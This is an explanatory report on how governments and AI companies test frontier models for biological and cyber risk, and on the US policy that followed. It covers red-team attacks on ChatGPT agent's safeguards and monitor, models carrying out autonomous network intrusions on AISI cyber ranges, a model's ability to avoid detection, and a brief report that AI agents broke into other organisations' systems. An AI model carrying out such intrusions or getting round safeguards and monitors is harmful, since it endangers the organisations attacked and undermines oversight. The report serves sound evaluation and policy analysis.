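Governments have so far used biological tests mostly to improve companies' safeguards. OpenAI gave the UK AISI and CAISI early access to ChatGPT agent's protections. The UK AISI could also read the monitoring model's reasoning, which an ordinary attacker cannot see. It found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing, and OpenAI patched them all. This work had a more direct effect than most of the institutes' capability tests, because OpenAI could fix each problem without first agreeing on how dangerous the model was.

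The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported national security evaluations at CAISI and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Screening makes sense whichever side is right about uplift, because it can stop a dangerous order whether the buyer learned what to order from a model or a textbook. But Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases of worrying biological research that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 and argues that serious gaps remain in DNA screening and in federal rules on risky research. The users in those cases were scientists, whereas the companies' 2025 thresholds concerned novices.

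Safeguards on commercial models also give only temporary protection. The second Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, and anyone who downloads such a model can try to remove its safeguards. The paper also calls for more uplift studies, paired with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now publishes reports that quantify risk across all its deployed models. *Section 2* reports that participants in a later virology trial scored 27% without AI and up to 68% with Claude Mythos Preview. The ratio is almost the same as for Opus 4 a year earlier, but the trials differed too much to compare directly. Participants using Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical mistakes on average, compared with 6.6 for those using Opus 4.6, so their plans were less likely to contain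 an error that would stop an attacker.

Testers are also moving from question sets to tasks that models carry out themselves. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues gave AI agents three computer-based tasks, including programming a laboratory robot, and every agent beat the median expert on all three. In follow-up experiments, a robot running scripts from OpenAI's o4-mini-high assembled DNA. The tests in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 include a simulated laboratory that the model has to run on its own (Turner, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026).

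Automation could make the Active Site result less relevant, because a person who uses a robot needs less manual skill. Turner's *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents plan experiments and operate the equipment. However, people built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and stepped in when machines failed. The demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not living cells, and AutoDNA's creators did not test whether a novice could use it for dangerous work.

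## The tests of Claude Mythos Preview and how governments reacted

In 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. In April 2026 it withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because the model had already found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software and could often turn a flaw into a working attack. AISI published its own tests of the model the same month, so governments did not have to rely only on Anthropic's account.

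### Anthropic's announcement

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced the model on April 7 and set out a plan to restrict access to it. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It had no plans to release the model generally, but hoped to offer models of this class widely once it had better safeguards.

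Anthropic reported that in a few weeks the model had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Most were zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's developers don't know about. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. The model found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance. Anthropic attributed this to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning, which implied that other companies' models would soon be able to do the same.

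Outsiders could check only a few of these claims in April because Anthropic kept most of the evidence private. It had good reason to, since details of an unfixed flaw would help attackers. Anthropic described some flaws that developers had already fixed, but for many others it published only a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that commits the company to a description without revealing it. Anthropic can later use the hash to prove that it knew about a flaw on April 7, but readers in April could not use it to judge how serious the flaw was.

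Some observers supported the restriction at once, including Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the restriction a departure from how companies had previously released their leading models.

### AISI's evaluation

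Officials had reason to want a second opinion on Mythos Preview, because a company that announces a dangerous product has an interest in making it sound impressive. AISI was in a good position to give one because it had tested models' hacking skills since 2023. It began by questioning chatbots, moved on to capture-the-flag tasks and then built cyber ranges. It had also given the same tasks to successive models, going back to GPT-3.5 Turbo, so officials could compare Mythos Preview with models that had been on the market for months or years and whose effects on real crime they could look up.

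According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level tasks. In the joint tests of late 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 36% of the British apprentice-level tasks. No model completed any of the much harder expert-level tasks before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time. Comparing the two percentages understates the progress, because in 2024 a model got credit for a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, whereas the 73% is an average over all attempts.

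AISI also tested the model on a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a company's network in 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of its ten attempts and was the first model to complete it at all. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens, and the model was still making progress near that limit, so a higher one would probably have raised its score.

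Mythos Preview could not finish AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the systems that control industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office network that leads to those systems, so its failure doesn't show how well it would have attacked the equipment.

AISI concluded from these successes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. AISI's ranges had no active defenders and lacked security tools that companies often have. The model also started with access to the network and faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm.

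Stephenson Harwood, a law firm, thought the evaluation had partly confirmed Anthropic's claims while showing that the model was not a push-button weapon. This is a fair reading, but AISI did not test Anthropic's most striking claim, that the model can find unknown flaws in software such as OpenBSD and web browsers. The builders of The Last Ones planted its weaknesses, so a good score is only indirect evidence of that ability. AISI planned to study it on real systems later.

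### What three successes in ten attempts prove

Three successes in ten attempts fit any true success rate from about 7%, at which the model would nearly always fail, to about 65%, at which it would usually succeed. If the true rate were 7%, the model would succeed three or more times in only about one in 40 sets of ten attempts, and if it were 65%, three or fewer successes would be about as rare.

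This uncertainty makes it hard to predict how much damage the model could do, but it matters less for deciding whether to take precautions. Even if each attempt had only a 7% chance of success, an attacker who could make ten attempts unnoticed would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

The sample is also too small to show that Mythos Preview was better than its closest rival, Opus 4.6, at finishing the range. Mythos Preview finished three of its ten attempts, and Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten. If the two models were equally good, all three successes would have gone to one model by chance about 21% of the time. AISI's chart includes 40 attempts at the full budget by six earlier models, including Opus 4.6, and none of those attempts finished the range. If all 50 attempts had been equally likely to succeed, all three successes would have gone to Mythos Preview only about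 0.6% of the time. But five of the six earlier models were weaker than Opus 4.6, so this shows only that Mythos Preview was better than recent models as a group.

The number of steps completed is better evidence, because an attempt that stops at step 25 counts for more than one that stops at step 5. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16, a substantial lead, though Mythos Preview's three finished attempts account for much of it. They contributed 96 of the 220 steps it completed in ten attempts. The other seven averaged roughly 18, only a little more than Opus 4.6's overall average. This comparison is somewhat biased against Mythos Preview, since it leaves out that model's three best attempts but none of Opus 4.6's. The case for a real advance therefore rests mainly on the step counts and the expert tasks together, and later results strengthened it.

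### The newer version and the pace of progress

AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview and published the results in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. This version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in three of ten.

The difference between the newer version's six successes on The Last Ones and the earlier version's three could easily be luck. If the two versions were equally good and their nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be about 37%, by Fisher's exact test. The newer version was still probably stronger, because it also finished the range that the earlier one had failed to finish.

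Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that Mythos "appears to have gained new capabilities". But the research group Epoch AI later explained that Anthropic's partners had been using the stronger version since April 7. AISI's first evaluation, which many people took as the independent verdict on the model, had tested a weaker version than the one already in use.

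The same post in May described a longer trend in the length of hacking tasks that models can complete. AISI estimates how long an expert would need for each of its self-contained tasks, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI had estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which means almost sixfold growth a year. METR's results for software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

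Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which both appeared in April, did much better than this trend predicted. AISI could not tell how much better, because its tasks had become too easy. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed a token limit. AISI had timed few humans on those six tasks, so their lengths are also uncertain. The evidence that models had become much better was strong, but it was too early to conclude that progress had permanently sped up.

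### Whether Mythos Preview was overhyped

Sceptics soon pointed to GPT-5.5, which finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, as the first version of Mythos Preview had, and matched Mythos Preview on several other tests. Its launch did not cause a wave of attacks or draw a comparable reaction. The sceptics concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated, or at least that people should be less alarmed.

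Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It treated finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills, because an attacker needs both and a model may be much better at one than the other.

Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into an index of exploitation ability and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. The intervals overlap, so the size of Mythos Preview's lead is uncertain, but it also clearly led on newer and harder benchmarks.

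Epoch AI found two reasons why the models had looked equal. Some sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with the early version of Mythos Preview, which really was about as good at hacking. Others had used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum, so the results could not show which was better.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. It counted serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. These increases could be due to the model, but also to Project Glasswing, which paid for a great deal of searching. A company that suddenly spends far more on looking for flaws will find more of them even with an older model. To separate the two effects, someone would have to give an older model the same budget and code.

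Some evidence suggests that older models could have done much of this work. AISLE, a security startup, reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. However, recognising a known flaw may be much easier than finding an unknown one in a large program.

The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, could compare Mythos Preview more directly with other AI tools because they had already checked their code with several. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw that those tools had missed, and it raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. But curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, so it had few flaws left for any model to find. The result is weak evidence of how the model would perform on ordinary software, which usually gets far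 less attention.

Companies in Project Glasswing were more impressed. Mozilla considered the model as capable as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks reported that Mythos Preview and other leading models did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. These companies had free credits and a public association with the project, so their praise is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison would be. Epoch AI thought the model's clearest advantages in this work were that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. Both save human experts time when a model reports hundreds of flaws that each have to be checked.

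On this evidence, Mythos Preview was not mostly hype, at least for writing attacks. But sceptics were right to doubt that it was a comparable leap in finding flaws, the skill that Anthropic's most memorable examples illustrated.

### How much the announcement mattered

The comparison with GPT-5.5 suggests that the announcement itself drew attention to Mythos Preview. The two models appeared in the same month with similar early scores, but Mythos Preview, which its developer called too dangerous to release, got far more attention. It also got more attention because the version that partners received was better at writing attacks, and because it came out first, when the idea that a model could do this was still new.

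Anthropic's decision to restrict the model also gave officials some reason to think its concern was sincere, since a company normally wants to sell its best product. But Anthropic gained publicity and close ties with large customers from the restriction, and it planned to charge Glasswing participants for the model once their credits ran out. A sceptical official could not tell from the restriction alone how dangerous the model was.

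Like the Bletchley demonstrations, the announcement also gave officials vivid examples, such as the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. This time the software makers could confirm the best examples, because they had to fix the flaws.

Officials warned about Mythos Preview's capability, but the announcement is probably much of the reason they acted that spring and talked so much about one company. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, a model following the earlier trend would have reached the same level around November 2026, and governments would have faced the same problem then. UK AISI says both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 prompted the international warnings that followed.

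### How governments outside the United States responded

The United States responded with an executive order on testing frontier models, while Britain mostly offered evidence and advice. AISI told organisations to install security updates promptly, control access to their systems and keep thorough logs. It referred them to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, which published guidance on using AI models to find flaws. Companies that followed AISI's advice would benefit even if Mythos Preview turned out to be less dangerous than it seemed.

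In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, warned that frontier AI could transform both attack and defence within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that China's top intelligence official and the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world financial system for the G20, expressed similar concerns. Anthropic had arranged to brief the board, according to *UK AISI Evaluation*, a technology news brief from Tech Jacks Solutions. Financial authorities have a particular reason to worry, because many banks rely on the same software and a single flaw could affect many of them at once.

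In September, 21 countries and the European Commission went further than these warnings and called for mandatory testing. But their call covered more than hacking and came five months after Project Glasswing, so Mythos Preview was at most one of its causes.

For several months, officials could not show the harm they had predicted. Martin wrote in September that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since the June warning, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On November 3, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. He cited the more than one thousand flaws that developers had fixed in one month in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) again reported no matching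 rise in attackers' use of such flaws. The NCSC also warned, in the title of *Cyber chief* (2026), that AI-powered attacks would reach critical infrastructure within two years.

Three weeks after Horne's warning, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It added that attackers were using AI to exploit familiar kinds of weakness faster and more cheaply, and were not exploiting new kinds. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, links one of the tools involved to an incident at the European Commission.

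These attacks only partly confirm the spring warnings. Anthropic had stressed that models could discover unknown flaws, but the attackers the NCSC described mostly succeeded because organisations had neglected basic security. They used cheap open models or bought access from illegal resellers, so they did not need Mythos Preview. The April advice to get the basics right was therefore sound, even though the model that prompted it played no known part in these attacks.

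The spread of open models also limits how much time a restricted release gives defenders. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight hacking model it had tested, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, down from its earlier estimate of six to ten. If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, attackers could have downloaded an equivalent between August and November, though it may have taken longer because Mythos Preview was so far ahead of the trend. Either way, the partners had months rather than years, and Anthropic was right to spend money on fixing flaws quickly instead of relying on secrecy.

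In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a larger programme with three levels of access, open to security professionals who can show that they qualify. The programme covers newer models, including Mythos 5.1. It gives more defenders access than the earlier fixed list of partners did, but it makes Anthropic's checks on applicants more important, because an attacker who got through them would face fewer safeguards.

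### Zero Energy

AISI acknowledged in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy, and began building harder ones in consultation with the NCSC. The same year, an accident during one of its own tests forced it to pause its riskiest cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on October 1 that most testing could resume.

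On December 1 AISI published results from its hardest range so far. According to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the Zero Energy range has stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted route to a successful attack. It represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the research systems and gave them no further guidance.

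GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. With 95% confidence, 12 successes out of 12 imply a true success rate of at least 78% on this range, and 11 out of 11 imply at least 76%. These results are far more conclusive than three successes in ten. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) quotes AISI as having expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

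The five hours in that headline, and in the title of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, are not typical. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The typical cost matters more to an official than the five-hour figure, because even the slower model's attack costs less than a skilled professional would charge for a few days' work.

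AISI again described the limits of its test. It had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what the public could get the released products to do. The range had automated protection on its computers, but no human or AI team responded to the attack. AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A configuration mistake also gave the models an easier starting position than AISI intended. The network was small, had no real users and used no cloud services, which most companies now depend on. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

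The main advance holds despite these caveats, because GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same network and never succeeded. But the caveats affect what the result means for a particular company. The most awkward is the configuration mistake, which may have let the models skip some of the defences the test was supposed to measure. AISI could find out whether it did by correcting the mistake and running the range again.

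Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". This seems to conflict with AISI's conclusion, but both results can be correct because the two testers used different targets and "hardened" has no standard meaning. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra was no better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection, scoring 52% to Sol's 51%. Zero Energy had nobody watching for intruders, so it could not show whether this weakness would have stopped the attack.

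What counts as hardened also matters for OpenAI's safety policy. One way a model can reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity is by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High", and said before Astra's release that it could not rule out the Critical level. Zero Energy comes close to the situation in that definition. Whether it meets the definition depends on whether a network without live defenders counts as hardened, which cannot be determined from the score.

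In response to the result, the NCSC urged all organisations to review their risk assessments. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026) tells them that advances in frontier AI have changed the risks they face. This was reasonable because a company can review its defences without knowing exactly how a model would perform against them. An expensive or restrictive measure would be harder to justify until AISI or someone else has tested these models against defenders who fight back.

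AISI tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy and expects to test other companies' models later. Until it does, governments can't tell whether those models can complete it too. Governments also had little warning from the number of completed attempts, since GPT-5.6 Sol finished none and its successors finished every attempt that ran to the end. For the next range, AISI could publish how far each failing model gets, as it did with the 32 steps of The Last Ones, so that officials can see when a model is close to succeeding.

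## United States federal testing of frontier models after Mythos

In the eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the US government signed testing agreements with three more companies and ordered a classified system for measuring how well AI models can hack. In September 2026 six company executives signed safety commitments at the White House, and in October President Donald Trump announced a task force on AI. None of these steps lets an official stop the release of a model, but three proposals in Congress would.

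### Testing under a hands-off policy

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the week of the Bletchley summit, and placed it inside NIST. The institute had no power over companies, so it relied on agreements, beginning with those that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024. Separately, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government.

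Trump revoked that order when he returned to office in January 2025. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) says American companies then had "a relatively free hand". In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new mandate focused on demonstrable risks, such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, and put it in charge of unclassified evaluations. CAISI was also to assess foreign models and oppose foreign rules that burden American companies.

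Federal testing therefore continued under the hands-off policy. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, CAISI renegotiated the two 2024 agreements to reflect the new administration's priorities. Companies no longer had to report test results, and the government again saw only what they agreed to show it.

### The agreements of May 2026

On May 5, 2026, four weeks after Anthropic's announcement, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the White House's earlier preference for rapid innovation without guardrails. The agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after public release and provide for joint research on capabilities and security, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier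 AI national security testing*.

Developers may also give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. This is probably the most valuable form of access in the agreements, because CAISI can test such a version alongside the public one to measure what the model can do and how much of that the safeguards block. But the word "may" seems to leave the choice to the developer.

CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations. The published ones include its 2024 tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which covered hacking and AI development, and later tests of Chinese models. Without a list, it is unclear whether CAISI tested more than 40 models or tested a few repeatedly. The total also doesn't show how hard the tasks were or whether any result led a developer to change a model.

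### How the June order was shortened

Trump had planned to sign an executive order on frontier models on May 21. He cancelled the ceremony a few hours beforehand, according to R&D World, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks called him. They argued that the order's 90-day review period would slow American companies in their competition with China. The order could affect Musk's xAI and Zuckerberg's Meta, which both develop frontier models.

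The order Trump signed on June 2 cut the period to 30 days. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reports that the draft had set 90 days as a maximum.

The difference matters because good elicitation can take weeks. A tester with 30 days can make perhaps one serious attempt at elicitation and has little time left to investigate an odd result. A laboratory trial as long as Active Site's wouldn't fit in that period, although the June order covers only hacking.

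### What the order says

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for advanced hacking ability and to determine the threshold for a "covered frontier model", but it does not specify a score or amount of computing power. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects military networks, then decides which models are covered, and several other bodies are also involved in the work.

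| Body | Role | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Decides which models are covered; helps to develop the benchmarks and the voluntary framework | August 1 |
| Treasury | Sets up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws; helps to develop the benchmarks and framework | July 2 and August 1 |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Issues directives on defending civilian federal networks; widens access to AI security tools; helps to develop the benchmarks and framework | July 2 and August 1 |
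| National Cyber Director | Advises on the clearinghouse, benchmarks, framework and threshold | July 2 and August 1 |
| NIST | Advises on the benchmarks and framework | August 1 |
| Attorney General | Gives priority to prosecuting people who use AI to hack | None |

The order does not name CAISI. The centre can contribute through NIST, but NIST's director only advises and is not among the officials the NSA director must consult on which models are covered.

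A developer that joins the voluntary framework can first ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The order also tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI tools for defence, which may include covered models.

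The 30 days end when partners get the model, which may be long before the public does. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes the period as running until public release, but that reading would change which models the order covers. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners on April 7 and had no plans to release it generally. Under the order's wording, the government's access could have begun on March 8, whereas a period tied to public release would never have begun.

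Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still be within the framework. The order does not specify which version of the model the developer must provide. This gap matters because the UK AISI, in its first evaluation of Mythos Preview, tested a weaker version than Anthropic's partners were using.

The order doesn't specify what officials should do if a test goes badly. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. This limits what agencies can do under the order, but it doesn't prevent Congress from passing a licensing law.

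The law firm A&O Shearman points out that the order sets no criteria for choosing trusted partners. A bank that gets a covered model early can fix its software before its competitors can, and a bank the government leaves out has no published standard to cite if it objects.

Other lawyers doubted that the framework would remain voluntary in practice. Ropes & Gray (2026) described it as voluntary "with mandatory implications", and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggested that it could become a foundation for more substantial oversight. Skadden also advised developers to consider allowing for the 30 days when they schedule releases. If most do, customers and officials will probably ask any company that declines to explain why.

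Agencies had until August 1 to finish the framework. Goryachev, a consultant writing on a personal blog, reports that the White House reviewed a final version with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on August 3 and 4.

### Whether CAISI had to stop publishing

A week or so after Trump signed the order, Gizmodo relayed a Wall Street Journal report that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had directed CAISI to stop publishing its reports. The Journal considered Trump's order a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Some officials disagreed with the new arrangement because they thought it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

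The order contains no instruction to stop publishing, but it is consistent with the newspaper's report of one, because it moves the measurement of hacking ability from a centre with an unclassified mandate to a classified process under the NSA. All that can be said with confidence is that a major newspaper reported the instruction and named an official behind it. How many of CAISI's reports the instruction covered, and for how long, is less certain.

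### What governments gain and lose from classified results

Classified tests can be more realistic. The NSA knows which systems foreign governments attack and how, and it can build tasks using knowledge that a public institute could not use. Secret tasks are also less likely to end up in a model's training data. If a model finds a working attack on a real power grid, publishing the details would help attackers before the operator could fix the flaw. Companies may also share more when they know that competitors won't read about it.

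The main drawback of classification is that outsiders can't check the work. The British and American institutes' report on o1 gives two different figures for the same score, which any reader can notice. Only a few cleared officials could find such a mistake in a classified report, and they might be the same people who made it. The NSA could also easily raise a secret threshold so that fewer models counted as covered. Congress might learn of the change in a briefing, but voters and most security researchers would not.

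Classification also keeps the results from many people who must act on them. A hospital's security staff, for example, need to know whether a cheap model can break into a network like theirs. The order allows agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it does not require them to warn anyone else. The US government can give classified results to close allies, but the ten members of the International Network probably could not use such results to compare methods.

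Much of this loss is avoidable, because a government can publish how well a model performed without explaining how to repeat the attack. When the UK AISI published its Zero Energy results in December, it reported how often each model succeeded, what an attempt cost, and which defences were missing. Defenders could learn a great deal from this without it helping attackers much. The NSA could likewise publish the number of attempts, the success rate and the main limits of the test while keeping its tasks and targets secret. It makes sense to delay a result that reveals an unfixed flaw, but the flaw is a poor reason to keep the model's capabilities secret permanently.

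### Whether Mythos caused the shift

The dates suggest that Mythos prompted the new agreements and the order. The agreements came 28 days after Anthropic's announcement and the order 56 days after it, from an administration that had spent its first year removing rules on AI. But the agreements extended a programme that had existed since 2024, and CAISI may have been negotiating them before April. The order mentions neither Mythos nor Anthropic.

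The order's contents suggest a link to Mythos Preview more strongly than its date does. The order deals only with hacking. It sets up early access for trusted partners and a clearinghouse for finding and fixing flaws. Together these look very much like a government version of Project Glasswing. In its summary of the order, the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) warned of systems that find unknown vulnerabilities and "generate working exploits" with little human input, which is what Anthropic had said Mythos Preview could do. SiliconANGLE also presented Mythos Preview as the background to the order.

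In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced that they could not rule out that a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and the White House responded with a few paragraphs in an action plan. Its response to Mythos Preview was stronger, probably for two reasons. First, software makers could confirm the model's best-known results by fixing the flaws it found, while confirming the biological risk would have required a long trial. Second, the model was useful to the government, which has its own networks to defend, so an administration that disliked restrictions could support testing as a way to get powerful security tools early.

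Mythos Preview probably triggered the order, although GPT-5.5 or a later model would soon have raised the same question. But the announcement doesn't explain every term of the order. Three phone calls in May seem to have affected the length of the review more than any test result did.

A few days after the order, Trump signed a second directive on getting advanced AI to soldiers and intelligence officers. Klare sees a more cautious stance in both documents, but notes that faster adoption of advanced models is also a stated goal of both.

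### The September commitments

By September the administration was responding to a different problem, as OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and some company leaders were calling for slower development. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from September 17 to 20, about six weeks before the midterm elections. In it, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought that slowing development would be good.

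On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed a two-page document at the White House. The signers included Musk and Zuckerberg, who had objected to the 90-day review in May. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026), which quotes the text at length, and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) give the document's title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and an order signed the same day told federal agencies to use it. CAISI later adopted the term in its own name.

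Each company promised four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep it from accessing systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
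- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The document covers biology and chemistry, which the June order does not, and applies during training as well as before release. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and accepted that writing the four steps into law may make sense "over time".

The external audit is a limited check because the auditor assesses whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company itself decides what is intended. A developer with a lax threshold for biological risk could pass by applying that threshold faithfully. Under the quoted terms, the auditor reports its findings to the board. The terms do not mention CAISI, the NSA or publication, and they set no capability level at which a company must delay a release.

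*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign the accord. Meta signed it, although it was not one of the five companies that had CAISI agreements in May.

Trump called the document "morally binding", but Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Its practical value probably comes from the board committees. Directors who receive an auditor's written report of a serious problem will find it hard to claim later that they did not know about it, and a court may examine how they responded.

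### The Super Intelligence Force

At the signing, Trump described a board of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". On October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, will lead it, while Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) reports that Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) will lead it jointly. The members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

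The FTC's role was a change from five days earlier, when Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. Duball had noticed that the FTC was missing from that list. The commission enforces consumer protection law, so its chairman could treat a broken safety promise as a deceptive claim to customers. Otherwise, companies could break their "morally binding" commitments without punishment. But Clayton, an intelligence chief, leads the task force and the NSA decides which models are covered, so the officials closest to the tests work in agencies that rarely publish.

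Trump said that the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. That is a wider group than the executives who signed in September, but being consulted does not by itself entitle anyone to see test results.

### What Congress could do with a test result

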